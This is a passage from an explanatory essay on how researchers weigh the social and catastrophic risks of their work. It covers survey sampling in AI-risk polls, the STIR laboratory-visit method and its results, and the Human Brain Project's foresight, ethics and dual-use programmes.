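AI Impacts tried to prevent worried researchers from being overrepresented by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Among respondents who had given little or no previous thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%, so researchers who were already worried cannot explain the overall median.

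Sceptics may have stayed away, however. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that the framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone invited, might have declined because of their opinions. Even if all of them put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which AI Impacts says is 5%, the same as the recorded median. Such refusals therefore probably didn't shift the median much, but it could still be off if people who were simply too busy to respond think differently.

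The UCL survey is more prone to this problem. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started it, a published response rate of 7.6%. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. People who enjoy thinking about the social role of science may have been more likely to respond, and the team acknowledges that respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, although much of the most advanced AI work happens in companies.

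Even with a perfect sample, self-reports can be unreliable. Interviewees who know that the subject is catastrophic risk may describe themselves as more thoughtful than they are, and researchers who call their colleagues indifferent may never have asked them what they think. A scientist who chose a safer strain of virus two years ago for several reasons may no longer remember whether misuse was one of them. Someone may also sincerely report thinking about consequences all the time without ever having changed a plan.

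More specific questions would help. An interviewer could ask a researcher which decision in a current project was the last to change because of a possible harm, what the original plan was, and who raised the concern. Even then, the interviewer would have only the researcher's account, whereas an observer who had been in the laboratory at the time could compare that account with what the group did.

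## Social scientists working inside laboratories

Since the mid-2000s, social scientists and philosophers have spent weeks or months in laboratories, watching researchers make decisions and asking about their reasons. Many have used a method that Erik Fisher developed as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado. A 2003 US law had called for social concerns to influence nanotechnology research, and Fisher wanted to know how a laboratory could do this.

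### How social factors enter technical decisions

*Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) compares the development of a technology to a stream. Upstream, governments and funders decide which research to pay for. Downstream, regulators and customers decide whether to accept the results. Researchers work midstream, deciding how to carry out the research. They partly avoid the Collingridge dilemma because they learn what a technology can do while they are still making choices about it. But budgets, equipment and supervisors' plans limit those choices, so Fisher and colleagues aim for small adjustments, which they call modulations.

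In de facto modulation, social factors shape a decision without anyone noticing. In reflexive modulation, the researcher becomes aware of those factors. In deliberate modulation, the researcher intentionally takes them into account and changes something.

*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who could put either a human gene or a mouse gene into a microorganism. He and his supervisors discussed only technical points, such as how well each gene would work. He chose the mouse gene, and told Schuurbiers that he was uncomfortable about putting "a piece of human" in a microbe. He later said that he had thought about this subconsciously but never carefully. His discomfort had therefore influenced the experiment before he examined it, and talking to Schuurbiers made him more aware of it. The modulation would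 have become deliberate if he had then raised the issue with his supervisors or used it as a criterion for choosing his next gene.

Fisher and colleagues treat awareness only as a precondition for change, so anyone who finds greater awareness among researchers still has to look for changes in the researchers' work.

### Twelve weeks with a visitor

Fisher's method is known as Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. A visitor, usually from the social sciences or humanities, joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and follows a few of its researchers:

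1. The visitor interviews each participant about the aims of the project, who makes the decisions, and how the work relates to society.
2. The visitor watches experiments and attends group meetings, learning enough of the science to follow a technical conversation.
3. About once a week, the visitor and the researcher discuss a decision that the researcher currently faces. They fill in a sheet with four boxes, for the opportunity, the considerations, the alternatives and the outcomes.
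4. The visitor shows the researcher the resulting notes, and the researcher corrects them. They come back to the decision in later weeks to see what has changed.
5. At the end, the visitor repeats the questions from the opening interview and compares the answers.

Many of the visitor's questions are simple. Schuurbiers asked students why they were wearing gloves at that moment, whether they would repeat a test, and whether their cells would survive if somebody threw them into a lake. A question about gloves could lead to a discussion of safety rules, and then of how colleagues ought to behave.

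Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, explain that visitors should draw out the researcher's own values without suggesting any. The researcher decides whether to change anything. Some participants at first deny that they have a choice. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, quote a laboratory director who told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here."

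### Changing a catalyst

Fisher did his first study in a Colorado laboratory that worked on nanotechnology and heat. He spent 33 months there, including 12 weeks of close work with three graduate researchers. One of them wanted to grow carbon nanotubes, extremely thin tubes of carbon, inside a quartz fibre. This required a catalyst, and the laboratory director's design specified ferrocene, an iron compound.

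The anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, who later used the method, retells the story in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. The student remarked that the material was "messy", and Fisher kept asking about it over the following weeks. The table follows the decision through the four boxes, using details in Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*.

| Box | What goes in it | The nanotube experiment |
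|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision the researcher has to make | How to grow nanotubes inside a fibre |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the decision | The fibre's size and properties, the procedure, the lack of a known application, the messiness of ferrocene |
| Alternatives | The available courses of action | At first only ferrocene, later also ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles |
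| Outcomes | What the researcher chooses, and what follows | The ferrocene experiment failed, and the ferrofluid one worked |

The student also changed how he disposed of waste, modified the equipment and wrote safety rules. The other two researchers made no such changes, although Fisher measured greater awareness in all three. Two participants who had resisted the conversations later supported them.

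Before the collaboration, Fisher had found no sign that the laboratory discussed risks or other social aspects of its work when it set priorities, designed experiments or wrote papers, so the visits probably prompted the safety changes. It is less clear whether they led to the new catalyst. According to Stavrianakis, it was better for the environment, but the student also had a failed experiment to rescue and might eventually have tried ferrofluid without a visitor.

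### Eight students in Delft and Tempe

Schuurbiers studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four in Delft in autumn 2008 and four at Arizona State University in Tempe in spring 2009. At each university he followed two students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. He only interviewed the other two, before and after this period, as a comparison group. His article does not report how the comparison students' answers changed, so it cannot show how much of the effect his visits caused.

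The most visible change came after he presented his observations to one of the groups. One was that several people wore two pairs of gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical, then opened cupboards without taking off the outer pair. This started an argument about safety rules, including the lab coat rule, which hardly anyone followed. A few days later, a member of the group told him that several people had started wearing their coats again. This researcher had been meaning to wear one but had expected to "raise some eyebrows", and started after seeing a colleague in a coat.

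The researcher already knew the rule and the danger, but needed a public discussion and one other person to go first. Something similar might help scientists who worry privately about more serious risks. It would be harder, though, because wearing a coat takes almost no effort and protects the wearer.

### Improving a project or questioning its purpose

Schuurbiers distinguishes two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, researchers get better at what they are already trying to do, or at following rules they already accept. In second-order learning, they examine the values and assumptions behind the work, including the assumption that it is worth doing.

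The lab coats and several technical improvements were examples of first-order learning. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work, and another realised from a diagram of his project that he had taken on too much.

Second-order discussions were common too. All four students Schuurbiers followed talked about whether their research benefited society and whether scientists promise too much in grant proposals. At first they argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful, so funders should leave scientists alone. Schuurbiers then asked how a funder with limited money should choose between projects. The students saw that the funder would need some measure of usefulness, which contradicted their first answer.

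These conversations changed what the students said about science, but Schuurbiers reports no experiment that changed as a result. He values the conversations mainly because they got the students to reflect at all. When he asked one student whether he would quit if most people opposed genetic modification, the student said he might look for a different approach if somebody gave him a good argument, then added, "I guess, I don't know."

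All four students questioned the purpose of research to some extent, but none is known to have changed a project as a result. This is discouraging for efforts to reduce existential risk, where the right decision may be to abandon a project. However, twelve weeks is a short time, and a doctoral student can rarely make that decision alone. Schuurbiers also hadn't given them a strong reason to stop, since they were mostly studying how to make fuels and chemicals with microbes.

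### Results from 30 laboratories

Schuurbiers's studies were part of a larger programme that Fisher directed. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a page from Arizona State University's science policy centre, describes the original plan. The US National Science Foundation provided $540,000 from April 2009 for ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each, one in their own country and one abroad. The programme grew from 20 studies to 30, in 13 countries.

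Fisher's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, says that participants came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies. They deliberated more about values in 83%, and changed a procedure or research direction in 66%. The visitors could choose whether to structure their conversations with the four-box protocol, and the results differed greatly between those who did and those who didn't. Converted from the report's percentages into numbers of studies, they were:

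| Use of the protocol | Studies | More deliberation about society | Changes in research practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or occasional | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |

All 11 studies that used the protocol frequently recorded a change in practice, as did 9 of the 11 that used it occasionally. None of the 8 studies without it did. If the protocol made no difference, the chance that all 8 of those studies would be among the 10 with no change is about 1 in 130,000.

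Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but there are others. A visitor in an unwelcoming laboratory might have given up on the protocol because nobody wanted to talk, and the same reluctance would have made changes less likely. The protocol also produces a written record of each decision, so visitors who used it could notice changes more easily. A fair test would have assigned the protocol at random and had someone other than the visitors judge the results.

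The 66% also includes technical improvements. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. In another, a researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, and found that they stick then. These may be good changes, but they are weak evidence of whether researchers will act to protect other people. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients, which is closer to a social aim.

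The best example of researchers acting on a possible danger to others came from an environmental engineering laboratory that threw nanomaterials into the municipal waste. One researcher called the conversation about this "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards he stopped the practice and called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous. According to Fisher and Guston, the group could not settle the question. He had stopped before anyone had shown harm, much as Paul Berg did with his virus experiment in 1971, though far less was at stake.

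### Companies, a pandemic project and AI

Some companies have let outsiders question their research. Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory?*, studied a nanomaterials company to see whether promoting a technology competes with taking precautions in the laboratory. Steven Flipse, another researcher associated with the programme, used midstream modulation with industrial biotechnologists in the Netherlands. In a 2013 article, he and his co-authors reported that participants became more aware of the social and ethical aspects of their work, and that all of them considered thinking about these aspects part of their job, though such a duty is easier to accept in an interview than to act on when a product is late.

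Yaddanapudi and colleagues used the method in a German research project on COVID-19. They recruited five early-career researchers, but one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. Of the other four, one looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and another redistributed project money within a research group. A third spoke more sympathetically about people frightened by the pandemic. The fourth at first complained that talking to the public took time away from the laboratory, but by week 12 was planning to take part in the institute's open day.

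Yaddanapudi and colleagues classify that plan as deliberate modulation, although they define the term as an observable change in practice. They also acknowledge that visitors may steer the conversation towards the reflection they hope to find, and that early-career researchers mature over 12 weeks anyway. With four participants and no comparison group, they could not separate these effects from the method's.

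They mention that researchers have also used STIR in artificial intelligence. The four boxes would fit an AI company easily enough. The opportunity might be deciding whether to let a model run its own code during training. The considerations might include speed, cost and what a competitor is doing, and the alternatives a closed test environment. The 12-week schedule would fit less well, because a team could train and release a model before the visitor had finished. Weekly meetings might also miss decisions that engineers make in an afternoon.

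### The limits of being a guest

A visitor needs the laboratory's permission to enter and its goodwill to stay. Laboratories that agree are probably more open to such conversations, so the success rates may not apply to laboratories that refuse. Schuurbiers writes that the visitor cannot let criticism disrupt good relations with the hosts. This limit matters little for minor subjects such as lab coats, but a visitor who thought that a group should stop its main experiment would have no power to insist and might have to leave.

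Some scientists are also uncomfortable with any talk of risk. At a safety briefing at the Los Alamos laboratory, Fisher heard the view that researchers should discuss only the benefits of their work and avoid the "dark side" of science. People feared that voicing concerns could lead managers to impose unhelpful decisions. They still found the discussion valuable enough to plan more.

Stavrianakis has a more basic criticism. He thinks the protocol helps scientists reflect within norms they already hold, but does not let the scientist and the visitor define a problem that neither would have seen alone. When he worked in a synthetic biology laboratory in Basel, a scientist asked him why another team had made a pig that glowed, then answered that they did it because they could and because it was fun. Stavrianakis asked whether the scientist's own work needed any further justification. The scientist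 said that it did not, and left the table. The criticism is too harsh for some cases, since the engineers with the nanomaterial waste did face a new problem, but it fits the many studies in which the main result was a better experiment.

Participants' verdicts were mostly favourable, though retellings slightly exaggerated their praise. One of the Delft students wondered aloud whether every doctoral project should include something similar, and Fisher's final report presents this question as a suggestion.

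Few studies checked what happened later. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left Tempe, the laboratory's director said some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought changes lasted only when they were connected to a student's own research motivations. If this is generally true, precautions that mainly protect strangers would be among the first to disappear, unless a funder or employer required them.

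Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, argues that visits to laboratories may achieve little unless funders and other institutions also change. His example is the British dispute over genetically modified crops. After years of public protest, the main funder of British plant science decided to give more priority to research that did not involve genetic modification. This changed which experiments laboratories could get funded, and Wynne expects such changes to last longer than those from a single public engagement exercise.

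### How a visitor could raise a catastrophic risk

None of the changes reported in these studies concerned a danger to humanity as a whole. The closest conversation was about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. Schuurbiers discussed its possible misuse with two of his four students, asking, for example, what would happen if everyone could order and assemble genes as they pleased.

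The Delft student with the mouse gene thought that building a cell from scratch might take another 20 years, and saw no reason to worry about it yet. Schuurbiers replied that 20 years earlier, few people would have predicted that students would routinely order synthetic genes. The student then compared the technology to a knife, which people can use for good or bad, and said that it would need extra regulation. A few questions had led him to take a distant danger seriously, though he left it to others to address.

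The absence of catastrophic risks partly reflects the choice of laboratories. Research on dishwasher detergent, for example, is unlikely to uncover a threat to civilisation. A programme concerned with existential risk would have to seek out the few laboratories whose work could plausibly contribute to such a risk, including some that would rather not take part. Funders could make a visit a condition of the grant.

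The visitor would also have to ask directly about the worst outcomes. The virus group from the earlier example might fill the considerations box with the cost of a strain, how fast it grows and what the principal investigator prefers. If nobody in the group thinks of a pandemic, a visitor who only draws out existing concerns will never hear about one. Schuurbiers was willing to introduce subjects himself, so his approach would suit this purpose better than the stricter version. The visitor could ask whether the next experiment might make the virus spread more easily, and who else could repeat it.

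A political scientist visiting the laboratory might not understand the answer and would therefore need help from a biosecurity specialist or a virologist from another laboratory. The principal investigator would also have to take part. Everyone should agree beforehand on an outsider who could pause the work if the visitor and the group disagreed.

Two of the method's usual strengths could become dangerous. STIR visitors record decisions in detail and publish them, but a detailed account of how a group made a virus more transmissible would be an information hazard. Visitors also win trust by making research more efficient. In a laboratory with a dangerous project, a visitor who found a calculation error or saved 15 hours might speed up the dangerous work.

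To find out whether such visits work, a funder could recruit 40 high-risk laboratories and choose 20 at random to discuss catastrophic risks, while the other 20 had ordinary STIR conversations. Reviewers who did not know each laboratory's group could compare its research plans from before the visits with its work over the next two years. Even 40 laboratories might be too few to detect a modest effect, but the comparison would separate the effect of asking about catastrophe from the effect of having a friendly visitor.

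## The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, a European effort to study the brain with large-scale computing, included social scientists and philosophers as members for ten years. The visitors in Fisher's programme were guests, most of whom left after about 12 weeks. The project's social scientists and philosophers had their own budget and contacts in every branch of the research, and some of them wrote about existential risk from artificial intelligence. The project is probably the closest documented trial of early reflection on such a risk, though most of the documents come from the people who ran it.

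### A research project with its own ethics programme

The European Commission launched the project in October 2013, with an advertised budget of a billion euros over ten years. IEEE EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible* dates its completion to September 2023. The scientists wanted to build shared computing platforms for studying the brain, and to use what they learned to design better computers. Some teams mapped or simulated brain tissue. Others built neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, or connected models of the brain to virtual robots. The neuromorphic and robotics work gave the project a possible link to AI.

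Neuroscientists were among the first to ask for an ethics programme. At a planning meeting in Lausanne in July 2010, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Yadin Dudai presented a "Society and Ethics Pillar". They expected people to fear that governments, armies, police forces, companies or criminals would misuse the results. By November 2011, a small group had agreed on most of the tasks the programme later took on. The planners had therefore thought about misuse before the Commission chose the project, when it was still easy to change.

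The programme received €3 million of the project's €72.5 million budget in the first 30 months (about 4%) and €4 million of €89 million in the next two years (about 4.5%). The first sum works out at €1.2 million a year, or about €12,000 for each of the project's around 100 institutions. The money had to pay for foresight, philosophy, public meetings and ethics paperwork.

The Graphene Flagship, which the Commission launched at the same time under the same scheme, developed uses for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. It had no comparable ethics programme. Its managers handled ethics together with law, finance and administration, while a team of nanoscientists studied whether graphene might harm people, animals or the environment. So the funding scheme alone did not produce the brain project's ethics programme. It is unclear which arrangement worked better, because nobody compared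 how often researchers in the two projects noticed a danger or changed a plan. Testing for toxicity may also have been a sensible priority for a new material.

The main parts of the brain project's system were:

| Part | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Lab | Social scientists at King's College London, until 2020 | Explored possible consequences of the research and recommended changes |
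| Researcher awareness | Ethics and social science staff | Discussed the lab's questions with the project's scientists and reported their answers to the lab |
| Ethics rapporteurs | At least one researcher in each subproject | Explained their colleagues' work to the ethics staff and reported possible problems |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Independent experts, unpaid | Advised the project's directors |
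| Ethics management | Ethics specialists | Wrote procedures, checked that research had the necessary approvals and kept records |

Other staff worked on philosophical questions, such as what scientists mean by "simulation", or organised public consultations. In *Ethics management and responsible research and innovation in the human brain project*, Rainey, Stahl and colleagues describe ethics management in terms of "meta-responsibility", roughly the responsibility for making everyone else's responsibilities fit together.

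A concern could in principle have passed through the whole system. Suppose an engineer had worried that a robot controller might be useful in a weapon. The engineer could have told the subproject's rapporteur, who would have informed the advisory board. The Foresight Lab could then have explored the possibility with outside experts, and the awareness staff could have asked other teams whether their work added to the danger. Finally, the directors could have changed the research plan.

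Some of the parts took a long time to work out their role. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) collects short essays by people who worked on the programme or advised it. In it, three early members of the advisory board, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, recall that the project first set up two committees, with 15 members in all and only vague instructions. The members spent their first months figuring out what to do. The committees merged in 2015 into a single board of nine.

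Even then, a few volunteers could not keep track of all the sensitive work in such a large project, so they ended up considering the issues that coordinators and team leaders brought to them. Such a board can help with a danger that somebody has noticed and is willing to report, but it is unlikely to find one that the scientists have missed.

### How the Foresight Lab worked

Early on, the lab decided to concentrate on issues that might arise within about three to ten years and to leave aside speculation about the distant future. Critics of speculative ethics such as Nordmann would have welcomed this choice. It was reasonable for a small team that needed the trust of busy scientists, but it also made the lab unlikely to spend much time on human extinction unless the danger already seemed close.

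The lab wrote its first three reports on medicine, neuroscience, and computing and robotics. For each one, its staff read the academic and popular literature, interviewed leading scientists and drew on earlier interviews with the project's senior researchers about their ethical concerns. They then held at least two webinars, each for 25 to 35 invited people, and recorded and analysed the discussion. Finally, scientists and outsiders met at workshops. They often started from a short fictional scene set in the near future, and discussed whether it was plausible and which research decisions might make a good or bad outcome more likely.

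The scenes helped people talk about consequences that did not yet exist. They also brought outsiders into the conversation, which a STIR visitor working alone with a doctoral student usually could not do. But a workshop lasting a day or two cannot follow a technical decision from week to week. The lab partly made up for this because one of its associated doctoral students was doing fieldwork inside a core brain-simulation laboratory.

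### Machine intelligence from 2015 to 2022

In 2015 the lab turned to computing and robotics. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *The future of robotics, brains and ICT* describes a webinar that the foundation and the lab organised on 9 October. Peter Asaro of The New School in New York gave a talk, "Are the robots coming for our brain?", and Anna Lührs of the Jülich research centre in Germany gave a commentary. The project's staff heard outsiders discuss the future of intelligent machines two years after the launch, when eight years of research remained.

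Nikolas Rose, Christine Aicardi and Michael Reinsborough finished the lab's report on the subject in March 2016. They thought it premature to talk about machines overtaking human beings, and gave priority to problems that might arise in the next five to ten years:

- emotional relationships between people and machines, especially in the care of vulnerable people and in the sex industry;
- the replacement of workers by robots and computers;
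- privacy, the misuse of data, and opaque algorithms in fields such as insurance and credit scoring;
- military and security uses;
- energy consumption and electronic waste.

They described AI mainly as something that would work with people and extend human intelligence rather than replace it. But they rejected the claim that the Human Brain Project had nothing to do with AI. The problems on the list went far beyond the project, but several of the project's branches could contribute to them. Rose and his co-authors found that these branches could be closely connected. For instance, a team studying how brains learn might have no plans to build an intelligent machine, but its findings could help the teams designing chips and robots.

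They therefore recommended above all that the whole project examine how its different kinds of research might combine, and what ethical and social problems could result. This was good advice, because the project's work was as divided as that of the Norwegian cancer project Politi studied.

Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues addressed existential risk directly in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (2018). The article appeared in a special issue of *Futures* that grew largely out of a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk. They considered both the existential risk from general AI and the nearer dangers of specialised AI, which does particular tasks. They wrote that the project could contribute significantly to the development of AI, and they used machine intelligence as a test case for the project's whole approach to ethics.

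According to Aicardi and colleagues, the project handled existential risk through the same foresight, researcher awareness and ethics management as other social questions. It had no separate procedure for the subject. Scientists can therefore discuss an extreme danger in meetings they already attend. But the subject has to compete for the same few hours with privacy, consent and many others that are governed by laws and deadlines.

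The programme's next major step on AI, a formal Opinion about trust and transparency in AI, did not come until 2021, five years after the foresight report. The ethics staff had begun work on it in 2019, with help from the project's AI researchers. In Bitsch's anthology, Achim Rosemann says that the Opinion covered misuse, commercial pressure, threats to democratic rights and the transfer of technology to other countries, among other subjects. He does not mention existential risk. Three of the Opinion's six recommendations set out further research, which included interviews, a survey of the project's AI researchers and a workshop on brain-inspired AI and robotics, held on 7 November 2022, when the project had less than a year left.

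Bernd Stahl, the project's ethics director, writes in the same collection that the ethical implications of AI were not "on the radar early on" and that the team took them up towards the end. This is surprising because the foresight report had appeared in 2016 and Stahl co-wrote the 2018 article. He was probably looking back at a map of ethical issues used to guide the project's management. The map dates from about the same time as the foresight report and arranged issues partly by how far formal rules already covered them. The Foresight Lab had therefore noticed AI well before it became a regular subject in the rest of the programme.

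### The 2016 report and AI ten years later

The report looked five to ten years ahead, a period that ended in March 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so talk of machines overtaking people is no longer easy to dismiss.

Rose and his co-authors were right in the narrow sense that, at the end of 2026, machines had still not overtaken people at every kind of intellectual work. Many experts would have agreed with them. Even in 2023, the AI researchers in Grace's survey thought that it could take decades for machines to do so.

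But whether a discussion is premature depends on how long people need to prepare, as well as on when the danger might arrive. If a danger is 20 years away and effective safeguards take 15 years to develop, work on them must start within five years, but a foresight team with a ten-year horizon would leave the danger out. For existential risks, a team should base its horizon on how long prevention takes, which for many risks will be more than ten years.

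The report did better on the nearer problems. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale noted that American candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These closely match three of the five items on the 2016 list. The idea of AI as an extension of human intelligence has proved only partly right. Many people use AI as an assistant, but AI agents also work alone on software tasks and complete some that would take a skilled person a day or more.

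The report was also right that the project had something to do with AI. In a closing brochure, the Human Brain Project listed new brain-inspired technologies in AI and neuromorphic computing among its achievements. But companies built the most capable AI systems by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with little help from detailed simulations of the brain. If the project's teams had abandoned all their work on AI in 2016, the field would probably have advanced at much the same speed. The project is useful evidence about how to get scientists to consider a grave risk, but it was never well placed to reduce the risk from AI.

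### Unpredictability as a shield

When the lab's staff asked scientists about the consequences of their work, many replied that nobody could foresee them. Most saw the project as basic research. They believed that they could neither predict nor control its effects, which might one day be enormous, and that regulators should deal with the harmful ones. This reasoning turned the Collingridge dilemma into an argument against having to answer for the research.

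The scientists had a point, because a team that studies how nerve cells connect cannot know which of its findings an engineer will use in 20 years. But they applied this argument only to harms. They hoped their work would benefit society, and the project had promised to help European industry. If its benefits were clear enough to justify hundreds of millions of euros, some of the possible harms were probably clear enough to discuss.

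Many of the scientists did care about those harms. The lab's staff often met people who worried about military robots or other misuse of AI, contrary to the common belief that neuroscientists and computer scientists take no interest in ethics. Yet these people seldom thought the danger affected what they should do in the project. This resembles the complaint in Nathan and Hyams's interviews that AI researchers leave control of the technology to somebody else, except that the brain scientists had ethics staff among their colleagues. Some people in the project even assumed that the ethics staff would take care of ethics for them, and the staff had to explain repeatedly that this was the scientists' own job.

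Narrower questions might have been harder to avoid. The project had to decide within a few years who could use its computers, whereas nobody could say what people would do with a brain-inspired chip in 2040. The lab later took this narrower approach in workshops on misuse. Its staff worked with scientists and engineers whose research seemed most likely to cause concern, and together they wrote scenarios about specific technologies, including one about the security of open-access supercomputing platforms. A project can change an access rule immediately, and scientists can see why the rule matters without predicting the distant future.

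### Research that had begun eight years earlier

The ethics programme started with the grant, but much of the research had begun years earlier. The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which became part of the brain-simulation work, began in 2005. So did the SpiNNaker computer project at the University of Manchester and FACETS, a European project whose successor supplied another of the neuromorphic machines. By October 2013, these teams had spent about eight years choosing designs, writing software and training staff.

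So although the ethics staff joined early in the grant, the research was already at a late stage. They came to think this is normal, because scientists usually need promising results before anyone will give them a large sum of money. Large grants are also the most likely to require researchers to think about social effects. This requirement therefore tends to apply only after scientists have made the most important choices in a line of research.

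This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on early reflection. The virus group from the earlier example might have been altering viruses on small grants for years before it applied for a large one, and only the application for the large grant would involve an ethicist. Funders could ask a few questions about catastrophic misuse when they award the first small grant in a hazardous field. They could also make better use of renewals. The Human Brain Project received its money in several phases, and each new agreement gave it a chance to drop or redesign something.

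### Compliance and reflection

In July 2014, less than a year after the launch, several hundred scientists criticised the project's scientific aims and management in an open letter to the European Commission. Some doubted the promise to simulate a human brain within ten years, and others feared that the project would take money from the rest of neuroscience. After mediation and an official review, the project changed its scientific focus and separated scientific leadership from management.

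The reviews also changed the ethics programme. The Commission wanted proof that every laboratory was following the law and ethical rules, so ethics management grew, and one member of the programme became ethics manager for the whole project. Some of this was necessary, since the teams worked with patients' records and laboratory animals in many countries. But at times compliance seemed likely to become the programme's main purpose.

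Informal conversations and formal oversight needed different relationships with the scientists. A scientist who is unsure whether an experiment is a good idea may discuss it with a friendly sociologist, but is less likely to if the sociologist's department also audits the laboratory. The Foresight Lab therefore tried to keep the two separate.

Trust was especially important after the open letter, when the project's neuroscientists had become defensive. They already trusted the doctoral student in the simulation laboratory, and they invited the student and a member of the lab to a closed workshop in London. This led to a larger meeting in Switzerland in June 2015. Over three days, which included arguments over beer, the project's modellers met outside researchers who suspected them of wanting to impose a single model of the brain on everyone.

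*Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, a 2023 review by Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, reports that the meeting had the unplanned effect of starting a conversation with The Virtual Brain, a separate modelling effort that later joined the project and became one of its key components. This is one of the clearest cases of the lab influencing the science. It made the project stronger and more popular with other neuroscientists. If the project had been dangerous, this would have had drawbacks as well as benefits, as would the time saved by the STIR visits.

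In Bitsch's anthology, William Knight, who worked on ethics compliance, is more optimistic about combining compliance with reflection. Most researchers know that they need somebody's approval, so a compliance officer may be the first person they ask about ethics. A well-trained officer with enough time can use that conversation to raise problems the researcher has not considered. The project's staff tried to work this way. They collected details of every task and met each year with the rapporteurs and the scientific teams' managers to discuss possible problems. The project had more than 100 tasks in its final phase.

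In May 2022 the project's official ethics review gave it the highest rating, "excellent", for the first time. This was a real improvement after years of poor or middling reviews, but the rating mostly measured whether the project met its obligations and could prove it. A project could earn the same rating even if none of its scientists had thought about the worst possible use of their results. Knight's approach would suit existential risk better if the officer had to ask about it, because a conversation that starts with approvals will naturally turn to patients, animals and data.

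### From recommendations to decisions

For most of the project, the ethics staff could only recommend changes. They said the hardest part of the job was getting their recommendations to influence the research.

They had the most success with data protection. In the first foresight report, the lab examined a plan to search hospital records for patterns that might identify brain diseases. It recommended assessing the privacy risks and having closer contact with patients' groups. The ethics staff and the advisory board included some of this advice in a joint Opinion on data protection, which they presented to the directors. A new working group turned the Opinion into concrete proposals, and the managers approved a data policy manual and a post for a data protection officer.

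The staff hoped to handle other subjects with the same sequence: research and consultation, an Opinion, an action plan, a vote by the project's boards, and checks on what people had done. The design was sensible, but data protection was an unusually favourable case. European privacy law was about to become stricter, hospitals would not share records with a project they did not trust, and everybody could see what a data protection officer would do. By contrast, no law required the project to examine how its brain models, chips and robots might combine into something dangerous, and there was no obvious post to create for that work.

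The critics behind the 2014 open letter got the project to change its scientific focus and management after work had started, because the Commission, which funded it, took up many of their complaints. The ethics staff had no comparable way to put pressure on the project. In their 2023 review, Aicardi and colleagues conclude that they had made some of the project's researchers more aware of ethical and social issues, but that foresight needs a mechanism to influence research priorities. They want foresight researchers to join projects earlier and to have an accepted role with the governing bodies.

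The former advisers add that very large projects tend to oversell themselves to win money, and then become too big to fail. The board found no effective way to deal with either problem. The advisers suspect that the ethics programme oversold itself too. They recommend more modest promises, clearer instructions from the start and payment for board members. For existential risk, the "too big to fail" problem may be the most serious, because the correct response to a grave danger could be to cancel the most expensive part of the project.

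The Foresight Lab's members also regretted that the project had set aside no money for a proper historical archive. A good archive would have recorded why teams chose one design over another, and who had objected. Without it, outsiders must rely largely on what the ethics staff and their advisers wrote about their own work. The staff and advisers are frank about their failures, which makes their accounts more credible, but it was easier for them to see which meetings took place than which experiments their work changed.

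### The dual-use working group

The programme's work on misuse lasted longer than most of its other foresight work. European rules limited the project to civilian research, whereas a US military agency paid for a significant part of the American brain initiative. The rules did not prevent others from using the project's published results for military purposes, so the ethics staff also considered uses that the rules did not cover. The Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *Public engagement in the Human Brain Project* lists a webinar on dual use in neuroscience among the activities the foundation organised.

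In 2018 the ethics staff published an Opinion that widened the definition of dual use. They thought the usual division between civilian and military research was too simple, since armies sometimes fund medical research and police forces can misuse a civilian technology. Their definition covered political, security, intelligence and military uses that could "threaten the peace, health, safety, security and well-being of citizens". It also covered research done without responsible regard for such uses.

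The directors responded to the Opinion by creating a project-wide working group, which Inga Ulnicane describes in Bitsch's anthology. Neuroscientists, computer scientists, engineers and managers met every two months to raise concerns in private and learn each other's vocabulary. Most were also ethics rapporteurs, who each wrote a one-page summary of the ethical issues in their part of the project and had to include misuse. The group organised webinars and student workshops, and discussed data access rules with another working group. Another European project also asked the team for training and advice.

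The group had several advantages over the 2016 report on AI. It had a mandate from the directors and regularly scheduled meetings, and its members already worked in the scientific teams. Even an excellent recommendation in a report needs somebody to bring it up at the next meeting. The rapporteurs could do this because they already attended, and they understood the research better than a visiting ethicist would.

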